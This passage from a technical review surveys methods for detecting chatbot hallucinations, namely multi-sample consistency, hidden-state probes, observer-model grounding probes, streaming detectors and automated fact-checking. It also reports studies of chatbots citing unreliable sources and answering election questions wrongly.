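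In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition of a repeated error: 15 samples and the model's main answer all had to have the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The same circularity affects this comparison. But the researchers also asked each model whether its own answer was true, which does not rely on agreement. The AUROC of this test was also lower on repeated errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, than on inconsistent ones, at 0.67 to 0.85.

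They also found that in the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. However, Farquhar and colleagues found a stable AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, though on an older generation of models.

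### Why wrong answers repeat

Whether a wrong answer repeats depends partly on the model, not only on the question. In the study by Darshan and colleagues, LLaDA and Dream both answered the same 347 questions incorrectly. LLaDA repeated its answer while Dream varied on 181 of them, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA said *Bleak House* three times, and Dream gave three different wrong answers.

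Part of the explanation is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled two versions of Qwen3-14B ten times per question. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1.0% of questions with the raw model and 28.5% with the assistant. In another model family, most of the change came from direct preference optimization, a stage that trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. The effect varies widely between models. The single-cluster rate was 5.5% for a small Llama assistant and 0.5% for Tulu 3, which was trained with a different recipe.

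Raising the temperature helps little. In Liu's main test, on 790 questions, the answers to 40% of the questions formed a single cluster at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 38% at 1.5. Semantic entropy is 0 for all of these questions, whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Token probabilities from a single answer did slightly better, at 0.603. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar result for answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, while the spread of the remaining token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

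In long answers, an early mistake can make later ones look consistent, because the model builds on what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common. A filter may therefore flag the first invented fact in a biography but miss several that build on it.

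### Results on newer commercial models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, with 50 samples per question. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, an average of 83.5% of Claude's samples agreed on the most common answer, but its accuracy was 48.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard expert questions, the expected calibration error of the agreement score ranged from 0.46 to 0.69 across the five models.

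Agreement is therefore a poorly calibrated score, but it can still rank wrong answers below right ones. An operator with enough checked answers could find an agreement threshold that works for a particular model.

Wang and colleagues also identify a statistical bias in the usual score. If the filter picks the most common answer and reports its share of the same samples, chance inflates the figure. Choosing the answer with half of the samples and measuring agreement on the other half avoids this. The correction lowered calibration error for all 15 pairs of model and question set, but usually by less than 0.02. Errors that the model repeats across samples are a much larger problem than this bias.

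The pattern also appears in agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same task by GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Across all tasks, runs that followed similar steps were more often correct. On hard tasks the relationship reversed for three of the four models, and 52 of the 61 consistent results were marked wrong. The definition of "hard" exaggerates this figure, because it covers only tasks on which the models averaged below 40%. In roughly 30% of the 52, the agent also had not settled on a wrong answer.

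### What it costs and when to use it

Sampling *k* answers takes about *k* times as much computation as generating one, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), and for agents the computation also grows with the number of steps. Comparing the answers takes further computation. With ten samples, semantic entropy needs 18 entailment checks if all the answers match and 90 if they all differ. SelfCheckGPT's most accurate version compares each sentence of a passage with 20 samples, so a passage of about eight sentences takes about 160 calls to a language model. The software can generate the samples in parallel, but it cannot finish comparing them until the slowest is complete, so the method works poorly for streamed answers.

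Developers can reduce the computation that repeated sampling requires. In Manakul and colleagues' test, four samples did almost as well as 20, with a correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.78. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to estimate semantic entropy with less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses classifiers to predict it from a model's internal activations. Liu suggests starting with token probabilities, which require no extra computation where the provider exposes them, and running more demanding checks only on the answers that remain doubtful. In Liu's experiments, 57% of questions needed only the token probability check.

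Sampling a model several times makes most sense for short factual questions when the developer has no trusted document and the model's provider returns only text. It needs no labelled examples or access to the model's internals. The operator should look up the answer or warn the user when the samples disagree, but should not assume the answer is correct when they agree.

Asking a different model can expose some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That figure comes from trivia and science questions, and models are more likely to share an error that was once widely published as fact. A second model would probably have confirmed Arizona's old deadline, for example.

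## Can hallucinations be read from a model's internal activations?

Sampling uses only a model's text. Whoever runs the model can also check whether its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, differ between accurate and invented statements. This takes one answer instead of ten, and it can score each token as soon as the model writes it.

### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information about the token and the text before it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

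A linear probe turns one hidden state into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds *b*. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, an invented hidden state of three numbers, (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), with weights (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and *b* = −1, gives a total of 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 − 1 = 1.8 and a hallucination probability of 0.86.

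To train the probe, a developer collects answers already labeled for faults, runs the model over them, saves the hidden states, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model itself does not change. The best layer varies by model, so the developer has to search for it. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a comparison of detectors on small open models, found the clearest signal in layers 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral and in layers 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen. Running a trained probe takes almost no time. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds for the probe, compared with 4.33 seconds to generate the answer.

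In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published SAPLMA, an early method that trains a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. A year later, in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues trained a probe without true-or-false labels. They sampled ten answers to each training question, sorted the questions into high and low semantic entropy, and trained the probe to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer. These probes generalized to new question sets better than probes trained on correctness, but did not perform as well as full sampling. Like full sampling, they miss errors that the model repeats every time.

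### Flagging invented names and dates in long answers

Long answers mix true and false statements, so a single label for the whole answer does little to train a probe to find the false ones. To get more detailed labels for *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (September 2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues wrote more than 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the names, dates, places and references in each answer and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinations.

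The researchers checked these labels in two ways. A person who independently searched the web agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Facts from Wikipedia are easier to look up than most, so the labels on ordinary answers may be less accurate. The same kind of labels also served as the test standard, so the reported scores measure agreement with Claude, including some of its mistakes.

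The training method deals with another imprecision. If an answer says "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the label covers the whole phrase, although only the last token, "02", may be at fault. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the penalty for giving probability *p* to something with label *y*. The first sum runs over all tokens, with ten times the weight on tokens inside a marked entity. The second runs over entities and uses only the highest token score in each. Suppose the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum gives a penalty of 6.3, mostly for low scores on harmless words. The second gives 0.11 because it uses only the 0.9. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns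 from every token and later learns mostly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

The researchers also tested probes with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that they added to the language model and trained together with the probe. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
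| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on medical or mathematical answers, so the signal is not specific to the topics they learned from. On long factual answers, at a 10% false positive rate, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented entities and the version with adapters caught 72%. Semantic entropy caught 39%, but the researchers used it outside its usual setting. They cut each answer off just before an entity and sampled ten continuations, which can differ without being wrong.

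Adapters change the model's answers as well as its hidden states. When the researchers trained them on Llama-3.1-8B without limiting these changes, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answers to the original's in only 35.9% of comparisons. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities raised this to 52.8%, with an AUROC of 0.89. A plain linear probe doesn't change the model's answers, and its AUROC on the same model was 0.85.

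A probe's training data matters more than the choice of model. Probes trained only on trivia questions scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia questions the researchers added. A probe built on one model usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal AUROC on text from another model. Checking another model's text takes an extra pass, because the probed model has to process the answer. Probes built on larger models were better detectors, but text written by larger models was harder to check.

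Obeso and colleagues then used the probe to block answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9.5, and right answers fell from about 21 to 9.6. The researchers call the approach impractical for now.

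The method is also weak at detecting false relations between real entities, such as when an answer names a real official and a real office but the official doesn't hold that office. The labels sometimes cover such phrases, but not reliably.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many hallucinations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used an extended set of similar prompts. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer from Gemma-3-12B, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, where another model had already marked the boundaries of each claim. In streaming use, with the first probe finding the boundaries and a threshold of 0.7, precision was 85 to 88% and recall was 56 to 61%, so most alarms were correct but about four in ten hallucinations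 went undetected.

### What the activations record

A probe finds whatever pattern separates the two groups in its training data, which may not be truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that draws on this association can go through much the same internal process whether it says, correctly, that Obama studied in Chicago or, wrongly, that he was born there.

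To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, of which it answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the token probabilities changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error was classed as "associated", meaning that it depended heavily on what the model had learned about the subject. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others. Detectors that use internal signals had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the others.

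By that count, associated errors are 16% of the total, but they are more common for well-known subjects. For the most popular subjects, 14% of responses were associated errors and 34% were errors of the other kind, so nearly three in ten errors were hard to detect. Users probably ask about well-known subjects more than this test did. Giving Arizona's old signature deadline may well be an associated error. Sampling also detects these errors poorly, so adding a probe to it may help less than their separate scores suggest.

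On short questions, a probe may not beat the token probabilities that the model already produces. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared the two on 500 trivia questions and seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Token probabilities did better on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, they had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.671 for the probe. The probes had few training examples, which may have held them back. But Obeso and colleagues, with far more data, also found that token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia for Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.94 to 0.92. The case for probes rests mainly on long answers, where the linear probe scored 0.85 and token entropy 0.74.

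Probes can also score a question before the model writes anything, which token probabilities cannot do. In Roy and colleagues' test, this early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and not one wrong answer became right. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader intervention might do better. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tried three other ways of choosing what to change, and none reduced hallucinations in medical answers. Prasad and colleagues had more success using the probe to trigger a check. When the probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it, and the result went back into the answer. Together with extra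 training, this cut hallucinations by 58%, and 35 of those 58 percentage points came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed.

### A second model as observer

A probe usually reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer. A developer who changes models must therefore train a new probe, and a customer who can reach a model only through its provider's interface cannot use a probe. Rathmayr and colleagues remove this restriction with the Grounding Probe, which uses a separate open model, the observer. The observer processes the source documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without generating any text. The probe then uses the observer's hidden states to predict whether the documents support the answer.

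It averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens, taken from a layer near the middle of the observer. Averaging beat using the best single token by 0.10 to 0.12 AUROC. The method then puts all the numbers on the same scale and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to the 512 combinations that vary most. Logistic regression, the formula given above, turns these into a probability.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth answers with human labels. Compressing the hidden states matters because each has up to 5,120 numbers, enough for the probe to memorize its training data. Without compression and with default settings, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training answers but only 0.80 on the test answers. Stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, worked about as well as compression.

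On 2,700 test answers, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The answers came from six models, and training included other answers from all six. When the researchers retrained the probe without one of the models, AUROC fell by at most about 0.02. This supports the claim that the probe works on any model's text, although all six models date from 2023. Pooling the models also inflates the result, because some hallucinate far more than others and telling them apart raises the probe's score. When AUROC is calculated for each model separately and then averaged, the best result is 0.857.

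Rathmayr and colleagues combined the probe with LettuceDetect, the token-level classifier described earlier, by adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times LettuceDetect's. An answer that scores 0.30 on LettuceDetect and 0.80 on the probe gets a combined score of 0.575, so a threshold of 0.5 flags it. The combination raised AUROC from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.924, and F1 from 0.792 to 0.820. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights give almost the same AUROC and an F1 of 0.804. The probe helps most on news summaries, where its AUROC is 0.838 and LettuceDetect's is 0.746. Only LettuceDetect can show which words are at fault, because the probe averages over the whole answer.

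Another method is to ask the observer whether any part of the answer lacks support in the documents. Rathmayr and colleagues did this with the same four models and used the probability of "yes" as the hallucination score. AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. Llama did worse than guessing, and the smallest Qwen model flagged very few answers because it almost never answered yes. A yes-or-no answer depends on the wording of the prompt and on the model's general tendency to say yes or no. Some useful information also seems to be lost by the final layer, where a probe scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower than on the middle layer.

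The comparison favours the probe somewhat, however, because it learned from 15,090 labelled answers, while the models had one untuned prompt and no examples. A better prompt would probably narrow the gap. But when Obeso and colleagues asked models whether sentences in their own long answers contained hallucinations, AUROC was also low, at 0.58 to 0.68, and training the models specifically to answer that question helped only marginally.

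### Catching an error before the answer ends

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes to track these mistakes. After each sentence, the first estimates whether that sentence introduced an error. The second estimates whether the reasoning so far rests on an error, and its score can fall if the model corrects itself. Both use an average of the sentence's hidden states, weighted towards later tokens because they carry more of the sentence's meaning.

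Claude 4.5 labeled more than 200,000 steps. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Llama, it ranked steps slightly worse later in the reasoning, with AUROC falling from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, its recall rose from only about a third of the errors in the first part to over 80% in the last, at similar precision. This limits its value as an early warning, because it misses most errors when stopping the model would save the most computation.

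At the final step, the second probe judged whether the whole chain had gone wrong. Its accuracy on Llama was 78%, but about 73% of Llama's final answers were wrong, so flagging every chain would have done nearly as well. The result for a DeepSeek model is more convincing, with 88% accuracy when about half of the answers were wrong. In the examples Lu and colleagues show, the second probe's score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several correct steps, so a filter that acts on it would sometimes interrupt a model that had already recovered.

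How fast could any streaming detector react? Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies a theory from industrial quality control. The standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total of evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)))

Here *x*ₜ is what the detector measures at token *t*, *p*₁ is how likely that measurement is in unsupported text, and *p*₀ is how likely it is in sound text. Sound tokens usually push the total towards zero, and unsupported tokens push it up. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If each unsupported token adds 0.8, the alarm comes at the fifth token with a threshold of 4 and at the third with a threshold of 2.4. But at the lower threshold, a few odd-looking tokens in sound text are more likely to set off a false alarm.

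In theory, the minimum average detection delay is roughly ln(γ)/*D*, where γ is the average number of supported tokens between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence per unsupported token. Itkin uses RAGTruth to estimate *D* at 3.5 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. With one false alarm per 100 supported tokens, the minimum delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The true minimum is probably higher because the estimate treats tokens as independent, which they are not.

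Actual detectors are much slower. Itkin tested them with 33 measurements per token, including text statistics, entailment scores and the generating model's token probabilities, but no activations. At the 1% rate, the fastest detector caught only 24% of errors, and took 11.5 tokens on average to catch them. A simpler classifier that judged each token separately caught 40%, but took 17.9 tokens. Unsupported passages in RAGTruth average about 11 tokens, so a user who sees the text immediately has often read the whole passage before the alarm. Holding back one sentence, as SentGuard does, would hide many of these errors, but only if the detector catches them.

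A 1% false-alarm rate is also worse than it sounds, because it applies to each token. The answers average about 120 tokens, so a typical answer without hallucinations would set off about one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to about 1% of such answers would require a rate near 0.01% per token. The same formula then gives a slightly higher floor of 2.6 tokens. A stricter threshold is likely to affect real detectors more, through longer delays or missed errors.

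Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which captures 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats per token. Recalibrating the score cannot help, and adding self-consistency checks among the measurements did not help either. Itkin suggests that internal activations might separate sound text from unsupported text more sharply, but did not test this.

### Who can use these methods

| Method | What the operator needs | When it gives a score |
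|---|---|---|
| Probe on the generating model | The model's weights and labelled answers | At every token |
| Semantic entropy probe | The model's weights and sampled answers for training | Before or after the answer |
| Reasoning probes | The model's weights and its written reasoning | After each sentence |
| Grounding Probe | An open observer model and the source documents | After the answer |
| Itkin's detector | The source documents and token probabilities | At every token |

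A company that runs an open model on its own servers can use any of these methods. The provider of a closed model could put probes in its own service, but its customers cannot, because the interface returns text and sometimes token probabilities, not hidden states.

For those customers, the Grounding Probe is the most practical choice when the model answers from documents. With the smallest observer, it takes about 60 milliseconds per answer on an A100, a data-center GPU. Rathmayr and colleagues have released trained probes, but each works only with its own observer, layer and numerical precision. When they accidentally loaded an observer at a different precision, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Like every other groundedness check, the probe cannot detect false information in the documents themselves.

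If a closed model answers from memory, the customer can still pass its text through an open model with a probe like the one Obeso and colleagues built. The open model will often be smaller than the closed one, and that combination worked least well in their tests. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognize a larger model's correct answers.

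## How does a filter check claims against the outside world?

Groundedness checks miss false information copied from a source, and sampling misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Automated fact-checking looks for outside evidence instead. The software extracts the claims in an answer, chooses the ones worth checking, searches for evidence, judges each claim against that evidence, and combines the verdicts. It judges claims much as a groundedness check does, but it also has to assess which sources are reliable.

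Two research tools established the method. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) breaks an answer into atomic facts, statements that each make a single point, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search instead, and a language model reasons in several steps about whether the results support each fact. Both tools grade models offline, not in live use. A 2025 successor called VERIFY retrieves evidence from the web and sorts claims into supported, unsupported and undecidable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) adapted VERIFY to chatbots that search the web.

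### One claim, step by step

Nevada has allowed voters to register on Election Day since 2019. Fortune (2024) reported that four of five chatbots tested in January 2024 wrongly said registration would close weeks before Election Day. Suppose a chatbot makes the same mistake and writes, "Nevada is strict about deadlines. It closes registration three weeks before Election Day, and some officials say this prevents fraud."

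**Extraction.** The software splits the second sentence in two and replaces "It" with "Nevada", because the search tool receives the claim without the surrounding text. The claim also needs a date. Without "in 2026", an old page could confirm "Nevada closes registration three weeks before Election Day", which may have been true before 2019.

**Selection.** Vykopal and colleagues' software labels each piece of text with a category such as fact, claim, instruction or question, and checks only facts and claims. A phrase like "strict about deadlines" is too vague to check. The researchers added a label for reported claims, such as "some officials say", because without it the software treated them as the chatbot's own assertions and marked them as contradicted. The label prevents this error when an answer describes a rumor to debunk it, but it also creates a loophole, since the software would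 not check "many people say registration has closed".

The wording of a search query affects which pages the filter finds. A search for "Nevada closes registration three weeks before Election Day" will probably favor pages that agree, including pages from before 2019. A neutral query about Nevada's 2026 deadline is safer. Wording also affects chatbots' own searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that reference sites such as Wikipedia made up 18% of citations overall but only 4% when the question repeated an attack on a candidate.

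In Vykopal and colleagues' system, a language model reads the five most relevant passages, each 500 characters long, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Such short passages can mislead the model. Suppose a chatbot says voters must register before election day, but the state allows same-day registration and sets an earlier deadline for registering by mail. A passage about the mail deadline would seem to support the claim, and the sentence about same-day registration might be in the next passage, which the model may not read. When pages disagree, choosing the rule that most pages state would favor the one that has been online longer.

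**Combination.** A strict filter flags the answer if the evidence contradicts any claim. Small error rates compound across steps and claims. If each of the first four steps handles the Nevada claim correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the filter catches the mistake only 81% of the time. If the filter wrongly marks 2% of true claims as contradicted, it will flag about 45% of answers that contain 30 true claims and no false ones.

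Checking everything is also slow and expensive. The short biographies in the MiniCheck researchers' example had about one fact for every four words. GPT-5's answers in Vykopal and colleagues' test averaged 466 words, so at that density an average answer would contain more than 100 facts. Rewriting and judging each fact separately would take over 200 calls to a language model, plus more than 100 searches. Ordinary answers are less dense, and software can process claims in batches, but this is still far more work than running a probe. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) list an outside fact-checking service as a possible last check on a model's output, but warn that it is expensive. A live filter for election answers would do better to check only dates, places and eligibility rules.

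### How much evidence helps

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models judge political claims with and without evidence. They asked the models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, had given more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. Guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17.

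Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The task is harder than the one most filters face, because choosing "Mostly true" when PolitiFact chose "True" counts as completely wrong. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when the labels were reduced to true and false. Models could also answer "not enough information". This probably lowered their scores, but it is often the right answer for a filter to give.

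Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it, and almost never cited a page. The newest of these models is from March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models search.

The largest gains in Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* came from a curated database. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, then gave the model checking each claim the three, six or nine most similar summaries. The best macro F1 was 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

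However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. Their test can't establish that the models reason well, because the models rarely had to reach their own verdict. The tests with search alone have a similar weakness, since the GPT models linked to the exact PolitiFact article in about 45% of their answers. The study is good evidence that a filter can apply an existing fact-check, but much weaker evidence that it can judge claims nobody has checked.

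### Whether the sources are any good

A filter that searches the open web can also pick up false information there. Vykopal and colleagues took 100 claims from published fact-checks on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. They asked four assistants about each claim in six ways, three worded as if the user wanted to verify it and three as if the user already believed it. They looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, and checked whether the cited pages supported what the assistant had written.

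| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Chats citing a disinformation site | Claims supported by any cited source | Claims supported by a credible cited source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 14% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 85% | 75% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 3.5% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 4% | 74% | 72% |

GPT-5 ranked second on ordinary groundedness but last on source credibility, so a filter that checked only whether citations support the text would miss its main weakness. It cited 20 sources per chat to Perplexity's six, which gave it more chances to include an unreliable one. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sites, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on them.

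In 58 of 600 GPT-5 chats, the system switched on a slower "thinking" mode. In those chats, 86% of the rated sources were credible, compared with 70% in the others. The system determined which chats used this mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The test probably overstates how well the assistants perform, because every claim already had a published fact-check, and between 63% and 90% of chats cited at least one fact-checking site. A Llama model also did all the judging, and neither measure shows whether the assistant reached the right conclusion. Still, a filter can easily rate the source as well as the support, because the software can look up a website in a list. But whoever compiles the list decides which outlets count as evidence, and that is a political choice. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, the sources that GPT models cited were nearly all credible by one company's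 ratings, but they leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded.

### Matching known falsehoods

Instead of searching the web, a filter can compare each claim with a list of statements that people have already debunked. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps such a list, called False Claim Fingerprints, and sells its data to AI companies. To find a match, software typically converts each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for entries with similar numbers. This is much faster than searching the web and then judging the claim.

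DeVerna and colleagues' database works this way, and it shows that matching can be accurate when the claim is on the list. The correct summary was among the top three for 96% of claims. But the researchers searched with PolitiFact's published wording, and a chatbot's paraphrase would be harder to match. A match also doesn't show that the answer agrees with the claim. "Nevada closes registration early" and "It is false that Nevada closes registration early" have similar embeddings, so a filter that relied on matching alone would block the correction along with the error. It needs an entailment check to tell whether the answer asserts or denies the falsehood.

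A filter misses new falsehoods because someone has to notice a claim, research it and add it to the list before the filter can match it. Searching the web in the meantime may not help. Ferentinos and colleagues describe "data voids", subjects with so little coverage that a few misleading pages can dominate the results, and warn that hostile groups create such pages quickly after breaking news. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources in answers about the war in Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest flagging topics that only little-known sources discuss. A filter could do this without determining whether the claim is true.

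NewsGuard also uses its list to test chatbots. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading products repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots searching the web and declining fewer questions, changes that also made them more useful. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at just over 28% across 11 products in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the 11 leading products again in May, but the report's public page gives no overall rate.

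These figures don't show how often chatbots mislead ordinary users. The January audit used only ten claims, all of them falsehoods already spreading online, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem it measures. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), however, found in an experiment that chatbots with web access exposed users to fewer state-backed falsehoods than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, though they also disputed the false claims in most cases.

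### Claims that are not simply true or false

PolitiFact's scale includes ratings for statements that are accurate but misleading. "Half True", for example, covers claims that are partly accurate but leave out important details. DeVerna and colleagues' data include former vice president Mike Pence's claim that US abortion law was closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's. PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False", but the answer depends on which parts of the laws one compares. A filter that can only pass or block statements needs a cutoff on the scale, and moving "Half True" from one side to the other would change whether it blocks many political statements. Adding the missing context is often better than passing or blocking the statement.

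The evidence on disputed claims conflicts. De la Fuente and colleagues treated these claims as a separate problem in their election test, writing five prompts for each state about past controversies or disputed claims and assessing how responsibly the models handled them. When good sources disagree, a filter should label the claim "unverifiable". That label is no reason to block an answer that describes the disagreement accurately.

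A verdict that was correct yesterday may be wrong today because the facts have changed. A filter that stores verdicts to save money therefore has to give each one an expiry date, and one that searches every time has to prioritize recent pages. Even with current information, checking each claim can miss omissions. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, 88.9% of the lists were incomplete. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and filing was still open. The candidates named were real, so a filter that checked every name would have approved the lists.

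### Testing chatbots on voting questions

Gardner's report breaks down the October test of seven AI products described earlier, in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the research and took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The rate depended more on the product than on the question. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors across all questions.

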